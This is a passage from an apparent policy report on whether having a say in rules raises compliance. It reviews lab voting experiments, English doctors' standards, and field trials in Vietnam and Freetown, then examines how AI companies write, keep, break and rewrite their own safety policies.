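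Neither a sense of duty nor fear of punishment explains these results by itself. Duty should matter most when there is no punishment, but the groups that voted did no better than the others in that case. Fear alone doesn't explain why the groups that had voted did much better under the same threat of punishment. Their members punished each other 30 times, compared with 36 times in the groups that hadn't voted.

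DeCaro and colleagues attribute this to the members whose preferred rule lost. In 19 of the 20 groups that voted, only two of the four members had voted for the winning rule. Without punishment, people who thought the rule would work badly tended to break it, which cancelled out the good behaviour of those who liked it. When there was punishment, people with those doubts kept to the rule, saw that it worked, and mostly continued to follow it after the punishments stopped.

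The students' survey answers fit this explanation. Immediately after the vote, students who had voted rated the procedure as fairer than students who had a rule imposed on them did, but they were no more willing to accept the rule (an average of 4.85 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79). Acceptance was higher only later, and only in groups that had both the vote and punishment. In this experiment, then, a fair procedure wasn't enough to make people accept a rule, and they also needed to see others following it.

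Each condition had only ten groups, so the exact pattern may not be reliable. DeCaro and colleagues also didn't override any votes, so groups that voted always got a rule that some of their members had picked, while the others got one that a different group had picked. However, about half the students with imposed rules happened to get one they thought would work, so the two kinds of group probably didn't differ much in this respect.

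### When people think the vote was unfair

*Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants could ignore the rule without being punished or losing anything, so any compliance was voluntary. The experiment did not involve a shared field.

The researchers recruited people online in sessions of 100 and entered them in a lottery for £100. Half of each session would receive ten tickets and the other half none. Before learning which half they were in, everyone decided whether they would give three tickets to somebody with none if they received ten, and 61% said yes. They then voted on whether the session's code of conduct would ask everybody to give or not to give. Finally, they decided again whether they would give under each code.

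In one session, the code with the most votes won. Apffelstaedt and Freundt corrupted the vote in three others, by charging people 20p to have their vote counted, by offering them 20p to reverse it, or by counting only the votes of people with household incomes above £40,000. In a later session, the computer picked the code by the equivalent of a coin flip. After adjusting for how people had first behaved and voted, the shares who followed the code that asked them to give were:

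| How the session got its code | Followed the code to give |
|---|---|
| Fair vote | 85% |
| Vote with a 20p charge | 75% |
| Vote with 20p bribes | 73% |
| Vote without poorer participants | 76% |
| Coin flip | 75% |

A fair vote raised compliance by ten percentage points over a coin flip, and a corrupted vote didn't raise it. The drop in compliance from fair to corrupted votes was concentrated among people who had originally kept their tickets. About 66% of them followed the code after a fair vote, compared with about 43% after a corrupted one. Two things explained most of the drop: whether a person's own vote had failed to count, and whether the person thought the corruption had changed the share of votes for each code.

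There was no premium for the code against giving. About 70% of people followed it whether a fair vote or a coin flip had picked it, and corruption had no consistent effect. People seemed to follow this code mainly when they expected others to. Following it was also in their own interest, unlike following the code to give. A safety rule that goes against developers' interests is more like the code to give, so the ten-point premium may be more relevant to it. But the sacrifice in the experiment was three lottery tickets, and the coin-flip session took place more than a year after the others, with new participants.

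This result makes token consultation look less useful than the voice experiment did. Students in that experiment rated a procedure as fairer even if they could speak only after the decision, but Apffelstaedt and Freundt measured what people chose to do. The result also suggests a problem for codes that a few large companies help to draft. A smaller company that believes the large ones fixed the outcome may be no more willing to follow the code than if a regulator had imposed it.

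### Doctors who wrote their own standards

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers playing for small sums, and professionals may behave differently. *Norm Enforcement in Social Dilemmas* (Dickinson, Masclet and Villeval, 2014) found that newly appointed police commissioners cooperated significantly more than students in similar games. When the researchers imposed a system of punishments, the commissioners also bore more of the cost of punishing others. People with professional training may therefore start from a higher level of cooperation, which leaves less room for a vote to raise it.

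A study of English family doctors is closer to the case of workplace safety rules. The North of England Study of Standards and Performance in General Practice, published in the BMJ in 1992, covered five common childhood conditions, including acute cough, bedwetting and recurrent wheezing. Doctors met in small groups, and each group wrote a clinical standard for one condition and received another group's standard for a different condition.

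This design deals well with selection. Every group of doctors wrote one standard and received another, so the writers can't have been more conscientious than the recipients.

The doctors changed their prescribing and follow-up for the condition whose standard they had written, but not noticeably for the condition whose standard they had received. The researchers also found that the children's health improved for one of the five conditions, recurrent wheezing, when the doctors had written the standard.

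The doctors' behaviour changed, so they probably weren't just writing down what they already did. The improvement in wheezing also suggests that at least one standard was worth following.

However, besides choosing the standard, the doctors who wrote it discussed the condition with colleagues, looked at the evidence and heard how others treated it. The doctors who received the standard got the conclusions without the discussion. So the study shows that writing a standard can change what professionals do, but not why. The doctors may have felt bound by their own rule, learned more about the condition, or been embarrassed to ignore something they had agreed with colleagues they would meet again.

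The wording also varied. Doctors could write a standard that suited their own patients and surgeries, but the one they received suited somebody else's. To separate the effect of authorship from these other influences, researchers would have to give recipients the same discussion and text as the writers, and withhold only the power to decide.

### The dispute over goals

Psychologists who study work came close to that comparison when they argued about goals. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had found that people usually perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with an instruction to do their best. Latham's experiments suggested that helping to set the goal made little difference, as long as the goal was equally difficult. Miriam Erez's experiments suggested that people were less committed to assigned goals and performed worse.

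Latham and Erez tried to settle their disagreement by designing experiments together, with Locke as a neutral third party. Latham, Erez and Locke reported four of the experiments in the Journal of Applied Psychology in 1988.

When Latham and Erez compared their earlier methods, they noticed that they had assigned goals differently. Latham's experimenters had explained why the goal was reasonable and encouraged people to reach it. Erez's had stated the goal curtly, without giving a reason. In the joint experiments, people who were curtly assigned a goal did worse than people who had helped set theirs, but those who were given a reason for their assigned goal did about as well as those who had helped.

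In later work, published in 1994, Latham, Dawn Winters and Locke found that helping to choose the goal made no clear difference to people's performance, but helping to work out a strategy for the task improved it. This would fit the English doctors, whose meetings were partly about how to treat a condition.

The participants worked on short tasks and had little reason to resist a reasonable goal, whereas an engineer following a safety rule may have to delay a product that the rest of the company wants to release. A good explanation might persuade someone to try harder for an hour, but not to follow such a rule for years.

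Still, the goal experiments suggest that some of the democracy premium in the voting experiments may come from people's dislike of arbitrary decisions. At Brown, a computer imposed the fine at random, and nobody told the students why it was a good idea. Apffelstaedt and Freundt used a coin flip. A regulator who explained the rule might get the same compliance without a vote.

### What would settle the point for professionals

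A better test would use the override from the Brown experiment in a real workplace and compare voting with a well-explained decision. For example, hospital departments could vote between two standards for preventing infections. Outside experts would write both beforehand and make them equally strict, so that nobody could vote for an easier rule. All staff would get the same training.

A lottery would then decide whether each department's vote counted. If it didn't, the researchers would assign one of the two standards at random. Some of these departments would hear the reasons for the standard, and others would receive it without explanation. Another group of departments would discuss the standards but have no vote.

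| Comparison between staff with the same standard | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Vote counted, or standard imposed with reasons | Choosing the rule adds something to a good explanation |
| Standard imposed with reasons, or without | The explanation matters |
| Discussion without a vote, or reasons alone | Being heard matters even without a choice |

The departments whose votes counted would also have to hear the reasons, or the first comparison would mix the effects of the vote and the explanation. In the departments that voted, the researchers would compare people who had voted the same way and report the results for winners and losers separately. An average could hide a minority that had stopped following the standard, which is dangerous if one careless person can cause an infection.

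The researchers would need to measure behaviour from records or unannounced observation instead of asking the staff. They should also measure infections, in case the staff follow the standard but it doesn't work. They should keep measuring for at least a year. The Brown sessions lasted little more than half an hour, which is too short to show whether people still feel bound by their choice after the novelty has worn off and some of the voters have left.

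The trial would also have to be large. If 75% of staff follow an imposed standard and 85% follow one they chose, as with the code to give, researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because people in the same department influence each other. A large hospital system could manage this, but a single AI company probably doesn't have enough separate safety teams. Several companies would have to run the trial together and let outsiders look at their records.

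## Does a sense of legitimacy turn into compliance? Field experiments in Vietnam and Freetown

Laboratory votes involve small sums and short sessions, but two field experiments lasted much longer and involved obligations that cost people real money. In Vietnam, firms commented on a draft safety rule, and auditors later visited to check whether they followed it. In Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, property owners helped decide how to spend public money, and the researchers then checked whether they paid their property tax. In both places a lottery decided who had a say, and the researchers measured opinions of the government as well as behaviour.

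### Asking 1,200 firms about a chemicals rule

The Vietnamese experiment concerned the rule on hazardous chemicals whose drafting committee had no chemist. Malesky and Taussig worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government. They started with a tax list of 18,701 firms and telephoned to find out which still existed and used hazardous chemicals. That left 2,635 firms in and around Hanoi, of which 1,200 agreed to take part. Most were small; fewer than one in five of those the researchers later revisited had more than 50 employees.

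Interviewers visited every firm between October 2014 and January 2015. Firms in the placebo group watched a short video about the chamber's efforts to collect views from business, which didn't describe the chemicals rule. The information group received the draft, a summary of the 11 clauses most likely to cost them money, and a video explaining those clauses. The comment group received the same materials, then answered questions about what each clause would cost and how the drafters could improve it. A few months later, the comment group also received a report on what the drafters had changed. Comparing the information and comment groups separates the effect of having a say from the effect of knowing the rule.

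About 13 months after the first visit, the chamber offered every firm a free visit from a chemical safety expert, who would advise the firm on how to comply and rate its compliance. The experts didn't know what the researchers were testing. They scored each firm on ten clauses using a five-point scale, and Malesky and Taussig counted a score of three or more as compliance. A firm's overall score was the share of relevant clauses it complied with.

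| | Placebo | Information | Asked to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 388 | 295 | 517 |
| Firms revisited | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft rule | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Let the auditor onto the factory floor | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Average compliance, counting refusals as zero | 36% | 35% | 40% |

The third row shows how little a consultation may mean to a busy owner. A year after interviewers asked these firms for their views on the draft, 42% said they had never heard of it, though in some cases a different manager answered the second time.

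The researchers lost about 30% of the firms between the two visits, mostly because firms refused the second. The losses were almost the same in all three groups, so they probably didn't distort the comparison. But the results apply only to firms willing to deal with the chamber twice.

### What changed

To measure legitimacy, the interviewers asked whether officials understood businesses like the respondent's well enough to regulate them. They didn't ask more directly about the Communist Party's right to rule, because few people would have answered honestly. Estimated agreement rose by 23.6 percentage points among firms asked to comment (from 49.8% to 73.4%) and by 16.8 points among the other firms (from 52.4% to 69.2%).

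Most of the improvement therefore did not come from commenting. Malesky and Taussig think every firm formed an unusually good impression of how the government makes rules, since even the placebo group had watched an encouraging video and been offered free advice. The extra 6.8 points in the comment group also make the effect look a bit large, because those firms happened to start 2.6 points lower and finished only 4.2 points ahead. These results all come from one survey question, which Malesky and Taussig acknowledge is a weakness.

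They consider the results on behaviour more reliable. They report that firms asked to comment were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the placebo group to let the auditor in, and complied with 42% of clauses on average, against 36%. But their statistical model also counts firms in the comment group as having received the information, so 9.3 points is the gap between the comment group and the information group, not the placebo group. The same is true of the 5.5-point gap in compliance behind the 42% figure. In an appendix, they compare the comment group directly with the placebo group and find smaller gaps, of 7.6 points for access and 3.8 for compliance.

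The comparison with the information group isolates the effect of being consulted beyond that of being informed, which is the question here. The comparison with the placebo group is closer to what a government would gain from consulting firms instead of leaving them alone. The gap with the placebo group is smaller because the information group did slightly worse than the placebo group, probably by chance. When Malesky and Taussig also allowed for differences between auditors, the compliance gap with the placebo group fell to 2.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

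### Safer factories or open doors?

The bigger problem is that 38% of the firms the researchers revisited answered the survey but wouldn't let the auditor see the factory floor. Malesky and Taussig scored these firms as complying with none of the rules, reasoning that a firm that turns away a free adviser probably has something to hide. Some surely did, but an owner might also refuse because they distrust a visitor with links to the state. Even a careless factory probably complies with some rules, such as having a tap near the chemicals or a "No Smoking" sign.

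This assumption accounts for nearly all of the difference in compliance. Dividing each group's average compliance by the share of firms that let the auditor in gives the average among inspected firms, which is about 60% in all three groups. So among inspected firms, those asked to comment complied no more than the rest.

Commenting may still have made factories safer. Being asked for their views may have persuaded some careless firms to let the auditor in, and their poor scores would lower the comment group's average and hide improvements at other firms. Malesky and Taussig make a similar argument, and they tested how much the result depends on what they assume about the firms that refused. The result stays statistically significant if those firms complied with no more than 32% of clauses on average, and disappears if they complied with about 60%, as the firms that let auditors in did. With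 a method that makes weaker assumptions and considers the best and worst cases, the effect could be anywhere from a rise of 7.8 points to a fall of 5.9.

They also looked at districts where more than 80% of firms let the auditor in, so refusals mattered much less. The gap with the information group was again about six points. That is encouraging, but those districts had only 207 firms, and the gap could be due to chance.

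The finding on access doesn't depend on any assumption about conditions inside the firms that refused the visit. But Malesky and Taussig hadn't listed access as a measure of compliance in the plan they registered in advance, and refusing the visit didn't break the chemicals rule, because the audit was voluntary. Granting access is better described as cooperation than as compliance, though a regulator would still value it.

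*Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, presents the result more confidently. It says that firms "ultimately improved compliance" and gives rates of 40.9% and 35.4%, but doesn't mention how the researchers handled refusals.

### Was legitimacy the reason?

The experiment does well at ruling out two of the rival explanations. If commenting had worked by informing firms, the information group should have improved too, but it didn't. Malesky and Taussig also sent 97 firms in that group the report on the drafters' changes, so that they had as much information as the comment group. The report made no discernible difference to access or compliance.

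Changes to the rule can't explain the gap either, because the final text was the same for everyone. A firm could still have won a change that suited it, but only 28% of the firms asked to comment offered anything specific enough for the drafters to use. When Malesky and Taussig dropped those firms, along with similar firms in the other groups, the estimated effect grew. The effect apparently came from the invitation to comment, which fits the laboratory finding that the opportunity to speak matters more than speaking.

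The firms that did make useful comments were, if anything, less willing to let the auditor in than the other firms that had been asked. The difference was 12 points, but after the analysis allowed for the firms' size, location and industry, it shrank to about 7 and could have been chance. Disappointment may be one reason, since firms' comments led directly to only three changes in the clauses, according to Malesky and Taussig's appendix. One firm asked for a shorter minimum distance between welding and a chemical store where a wall stood between them. The drafters shortened it for everyone, with or without a wall.

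*The danger of not listening to firms* (Malesky and Taussig, 2017), another study of Vietnamese firms, found that taking part made firms more likely to comply only if they saw the government as responsive to their input. Firms that took part and didn't see it as responsive were less likely to comply than firms that hadn't taken part. A regulator that hopes to get the benefits of consultation without changing anything may succeed the first time, but firms can read the final rule and see whether their input made a difference.

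The evidence is weakest on whether firms' opinions affected their behaviour. If firms let auditors in because they thought well of the regulator, those that already thought well of it at the start should have been more willing to do so, but agreement with the survey question at the first visit predicted neither access nor compliance. A single question is a crude measure and could have missed a real link. Still, the experiment shows only that asking firms for comments changed what they thought and what they did, not that one led to the other. The chamber asked these firms for advice a year before it asked them for a favour, so some may simply have returned the courtesy.

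### Town halls on WhatsApp

The Freetown experiment tested the same link with better records of behaviour. Grieco, Kamara and colleagues ran it with the city council during a contentious property tax reform, and reported it in *Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States* (2025). The reform raised the total owed fivefold, mostly on more valuable properties. The council had little capacity to pursue people who didn't pay, so it depended heavily on their willingness to pay.

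The researchers recruited 3,618 property owners, paired those with similar characteristics, and invited one owner from each pair to an online town hall. Of the 1,809 invited, 1,457 joined. The town halls were WhatsApp groups of 17 to 37 owners from the same ward, and they ran for about five weeks in early 2021. Owners discussed what their ward needed, sent proposals to the mayor and their local councillor, and watched video responses from both politicians. They then voted on how to spend about $1,500. Water projects won in 28 of the 30 wards.

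Builders finished nearly all the projects by the end of the year. Everybody in a ward could use the new tap or water tank, whether or not they had joined the town hall, so the comparison separates the effect of taking part from the effect of a better water supply. The one complication is that only the invited owners received a phone call saying the project was finished.

Grieco and colleagues measured legitimacy with nine survey questions, including whether people could make their views known to the government, how corrupt and efficient the council was, and how well the mayor was doing. By the final survey, all nine answers had improved among owners who took part, compared with those who weren't invited. Their belief that they could voice their opinions rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, and their approval of the mayor rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

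Opinions about corruption took longer to improve. Just after the vote, participants thought the council was more corrupt than other owners did, perhaps because they suspected somebody would pocket the money. They changed their minds only after they saw the council deliver the projects people had chosen.

Some of this goodwill was based on a misunderstanding. The $1,500 came from the research budget, but the researchers didn't tell participants this, and 84% thought the council had paid.

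### Better opinions, same tax payments

Unlike the Vietnamese audits, the council's tax records covered every owner in the study, including those who stopped answering surveys. They also recorded payments directly, so the researchers didn't have to rely on anyone's judgement. The study's entry in a public trial registry, *Strengthening Fiscal Contracts Through Digital Town Halls in Freetown, Sierra Leone* (Grieco, 2025), lists tax compliance as the main outcome.

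In 2022, 29.1% of the owners who weren't invited paid any property tax. The estimated effect of taking part was a drop of 1.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about 2.3 points. Results were similar for 2021 and for the amount paid. So the town halls clearly improved opinions of the government, but had at most a small positive effect on whether people paid their taxes.

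Grieco and colleagues then found that the average combined two opposite effects. Among people who felt close to the mayor's party, taking part raised the share who paid by 7.4 percentage points, from a base of 23.3%, while among everyone else it lowered the share by 4.0 points. Only about a quarter of the owners supported the mayor's party, so the smaller fall in the larger group cancelled out the rise.

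They explain this through what they call partisan cues. The mayor championed the tax reform, while the rival party, which controlled the national government, opposed it. In the town halls, owners heard the mayor argue for the tax, and they became more interested in politics in general. On this account, they learned where each party stood and moved towards their own party's position. Attitudes also split this way, as the mayor's supporters became more willing to pay higher taxes for better services and other people became less willing. Yet both camps came to see the council as more legitimate, including the one that became less willing to pay higher taxes.

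The researchers checked several other explanations. Supporters and non-supporters of the mayor's party were similar in wealth and education, wanted similar projects, and held similar views on whether the rich should pay more. The projects were somewhat closer to supporters' homes, but the effect on payment wasn't larger where this difference was greatest. Taking part also had no lasting effect on whether people thought the tax was fair or expected the council to punish them for not paying.

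The partisan explanation is plausible but not well established. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and party support can't be randomly assigned. The International Growth Centre's article about the study, *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?*, says that compliance fell among "opponents of the mayor's party". But most of these people were not declared opponents. About half of all the owners either supported no party or declined to answer, and only a fifth supported the main rival. The estimated effect was negative in each of these groups, but none of the estimates was clearly different from zero. It's also unclear which party's cue would have influenced people who had no party.

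### Why the two experiments differ

The results may differ partly because compliance was measured differently. In both places, having a say improved people's opinion of the government. In Freetown, where complete records existed, better opinions didn't lead to more compliance. In Vietnam they seemed to, but that conclusion holds only if firms that refused an audit were much less compliant than the others. Complete records of chemical safety in Vietnam might also have shown no effect.

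But there is also good reason to think that having a say might work better in Vietnam, where the firms commented on the rule they later had to follow. The owners in Freetown chose a water tap but had no say over how much tax they owed. The Freetown experiment therefore tests whether general goodwill towards an authority makes people obey its other demands, but not whether the owners would have paid more willingly if they had helped to set the tax. Procedural justice theory predicts that goodwill carries over in this way, so the result does count against the theory.

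Compliance was also more in people's self-interest in Vietnam than in Freetown. A factory owner who separates reactive chemicals is less likely to lose the factory, and owners of small firms often work on the premises. Someone who pays property tax bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the city. Having a say may be enough to persuade people to do something that already partly benefits them, but not to give money away.

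The two cases also differed politically. The chemicals rule was technical, and Vietnam has only one legal party, so firms had no rival party to follow. In Freetown, the mayor and the national government were openly fighting over the tax. A consultation draws attention to a rule, and if people disagree about the rule along party lines, more attention may make some of them less willing to comply.

### How much weakening would cancel the gain

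The Vietnamese figures can help answer a practical question. If letting firms take part makes them comply more but also makes the rule weaker, how much weakening is too much? As a simple model, suppose that

protection = stringency × compliance

where stringency is the share of harm the rule would prevent if everybody followed it. Taking the published figures at face value, compliance rises from 36% to 42%. Protection stays the same if stringency falls to 36/42, or 0.857, of what it was. A rule about 14% weaker would therefore cancel the whole gain.

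As an invented example, suppose an AI safety test catches 70% of dangerous models when companies run it, and they run it before 36% of releases. Overall, it catches 25.2% of dangerous models. Now suppose the companies get a say in the test. They run it before 42% of releases, but they also persuade the drafters to shorten it, so it catches only 60% of dangerous models when run. The overall share is still 25.2%.

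The answer depends heavily on the starting point:

| Compliance without a say | Compliance with a say | Weakening that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 42% (published figures) | 14% |
| 36% | 40% (plain averages for the placebo and comment groups) | 10% |
| 90% | 96% (the same rise in points) | 6% |
| 90% | 90.9% (the same proportion of violations removed) | 1% |
| 90% | 100% (perfect compliance) | 10% |

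Rounding could put 36 and 42 each off by up to half a point, so even in the first row the break-even figure could be anywhere from 12% to 16%. The uncertainty about refusals matters far more, because if the true effect on compliance is zero or negative, no weakening is worth accepting.

When compliance is already 90%, a rise of six points would remove more than half of the remaining violations, which is a lot to expect from a consultation. In Vietnam, the same rise removed only about 9% of violations. If consultation removed the same share of violations in an industry with 90% compliance, making the rule 1% weaker would cancel the benefit. Even perfect compliance in that industry couldn't make up for a rule more than 10% weaker. The case for accepting weaker rules in exchange for cooperation is therefore strongest where hardly anyone follows the rules. J-PAL reports that Vietnam's labour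 ministry thought fewer than 10% of firms complied with worker safety rules around the time of the experiment.

The calculation also assumes that everyone bound by the rule gets a say. A weaker rule applies to all firms, but only those that were consulted may feel heard. If only a tenth of firms take part, average compliance rises from 36% to 36.6%, and weakening the rule by 2% would more than cancel the gain.

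Protection may not be proportional to stringency or compliance. Cutting the distance between welding and a chemical store by a quarter might hardly matter, or it might put the chemicals within reach of the sparks. If a single accident could be catastrophic, protection depends on whether the most dangerous firm complies, and average compliance is a poor guide to that. A weaker rule is also usually easier to follow, so compliance could rise further and make up for some of the lost protection.

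### What might carry over to AI companies

Neither experiment included an AI company, so anything they suggest about AI developers is inference. In Vietnam, the effect came from firms with 10 to 200 employees, where access rose by about 12 points and compliance by 8. Firms with fewer than 10 employees showed no clear effect. Among firms with more than 200, the comment group did much worse than the information group on both measures. There were few such firms, so the size of that difference means little, but the experiment gives no reason to expect large companies to respond well.

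The reason may be that small Vietnamese firms weren't used to anybody asking for their views, so a visit from the chamber was a pleasant surprise. In a 2016 survey that Malesky and Taussig cite, 61% of private firms said the state favoured large, well-connected ones. A leading AI company has lobbyists and lawyers, and officials already take its calls, so one more invitation to comment probably won't change its view of the government much. Small AI developers are more like the Vietnamese firms in this respect, and might respond better.

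A well-advised company will also notice what happened to its comments. If companies comply less when they feel ignored, as the 2017 study found, drafters will be under pressure to make concessions. For factory owners that could mean allowing an alternative to a washing basin, but for an AI company it might mean a weaker test. The companies needn't threaten anyone, because the drafters want their cooperation and know that concessions help to get it.

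The cases also differ in who is harmed by violations. Malesky and Taussig say more research is needed on whether their result extends to environmental and food safety rules, where more of the harm from violations falls on outsiders. AI safety rules are often of this kind. An AI company would suffer if its model caused a disaster, but most of the victims would be other people. In this respect, running a costly safety test is more like paying Freetown's property tax than like keeping chemicals apart in one's own warehouse.

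The Freetown experiment also suggests that if one company publicly supports a code and its rival publicly opposes it, consulting both may mainly teach each company's staff which side they are expected to take. The staff could think the drafters were fair and still resist the code.

The finding most worth testing on AI companies is that being asked for comments made Vietnamese firms more willing to let chemical safety auditors in. Outside evaluators of AI also need companies to give them access. If early consultation made an AI company even a little more willing to let outsiders test its models or inspect its records, regulators would learn more about what it was doing and could measure compliance directly.

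## Do AI companies follow safety policies they write themselves?

The leading AI companies write their own safety policies, judge whether they have met them, and can change them. None of the groups in the experiments had that much control. The Vietnamese factory owners, for example, commented on a rule that somebody else wrote. The companies' record of following their own policies is mixed, which suggests that writing the rules is not enough to ensure compliance. The record is also hard to assess because the policies keep changing.

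### Who writes the policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer and the chief executive propose any changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to each Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models, and to the release plans that depend on it. The officer interprets the policy and is one of the people who receive complaints that someone has broken it.

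So the two people who propose the rule also largely decide whether the company has met it. But the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by rivals' models. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

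At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), changes to the framework go through the same process, and management can act without the group. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a governance section only in April 2026. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement. According to Google (2026), an internal forum called Launch Review approves new model releases.

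None of the three companies gives ordinary staff a vote on its safety policy. Anthropic's policy requires it to seek staff feedback on Risk Reports, but not on changes to the policy. A researcher there can therefore criticise the company's account of its risks without having had a say in which risks are too high. Informal comments sometimes change the wording. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, readers told the company that two passages were unclear, and it revised them.

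### Changing a rule instead of breaking it

An AI company can rewrite its safety policy much faster than a government can change a regulation. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a commitment without advance notice. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and still listed the July version as current in early December.

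A count of broken promises may therefore miss cases where a company changed a promise it was about to break. But many changes are reasonable. In 2023 the companies were writing rules for models that nobody had built yet, and some of those rules were bound to be wrong. Rewritten promises need their own category, separate from kept and broken ones.

### Promises the companies kept

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its update log. It also published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, in line with its promise of one every three to six months.

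Anthropic kept its promise to publish the February report, and did so on time, but criticism from METR, an evaluation organisation, suggests that keeping the promise did not ensure a well-supported report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined the part about AI systems that automate AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a survey on how people used the model for its sample size, wording and broad questions, and said the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

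In another success, Anthropic met a more demanding test. Its goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but against a standard it had set in advance. It describes its roadmap targets as public goals and "not hard commitments", so missing this one would not have broken the policy.

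### Promises the companies broke

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of safety tests three days late.
- It changed its tests of how well a model could act on its own without first updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
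- Tests in one area weren't designed to leave the promised safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic said that all four posed minimal risk. That is plausible for a three-day delay, but the missing techniques matter more, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic said it had disclosed these gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities.

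Anthropic then made two of the four promises easier to keep. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with a looser requirement. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Under the new interval, the late tests would have been nearly three months early. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance.

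Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a much larger failure in August 2026. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logs.

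For most of that period, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to give sufficiently trusted users models with weaker filters if it used access controls and monitoring instead. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but had vetted many of them too loosely to stop even the less capable kind of attacker, and nobody was monitoring the exchanges. This seems to have fallen short of the policy's standard.

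Anthropic said it hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. It revised that report's assessment of its models' risk from "very low" to "low". It also had an AI model search the exchanges for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it now thinks similar unknown gaps are more likely.

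Nobody appears to have decided to break the rule in this case. A setting was wrong, and it went unnoticed for eleven months. The legitimacy view and the outside-pressure view are both about whether people want to comply, so they do little to explain this kind of failure, which could happen even at a company that felt completely bound by a policy it wrote.

Companies have also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In both cases the company relied on its own classification of the model. A company that decides which of its models count as "frontier" or fully released may be able to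 avoid a promise that covers only those models, without breaking or rewriting it.

Most of the known breaches are Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that Anthropic breaks its rules more often than its rivals do, because a company that looked less carefully or kept its findings private would have fewer known breaches. Anthropic disclosed the testing shortfalls and the missing filters itself, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

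### Promises the companies rewrote

| Date | Change | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | The rival's release could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's main security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model don't change the risk much |
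| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards | If careful companies stop alone, careless ones set the pace |
| May 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons | The new wording matches the real threat better |
| July 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for automated AI research | The threshold should capture runaway acceleration, not steady progress |

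The February 2026 change was the most important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

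Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everybody else, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes no such promise for a close race against at least one careless company, which is the situation that worries people most.

OpenAI's 2025 clause follows similar reasoning but has more conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a system, and it must judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival and announce the change, so if it follows its framework, outsiders should at least be able to tell when it uses the clause.

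Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that experts disagreed about the update as a whole. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but the new framework allows it to release riskier models if they have enough safeguards. OpenAI argued in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable.

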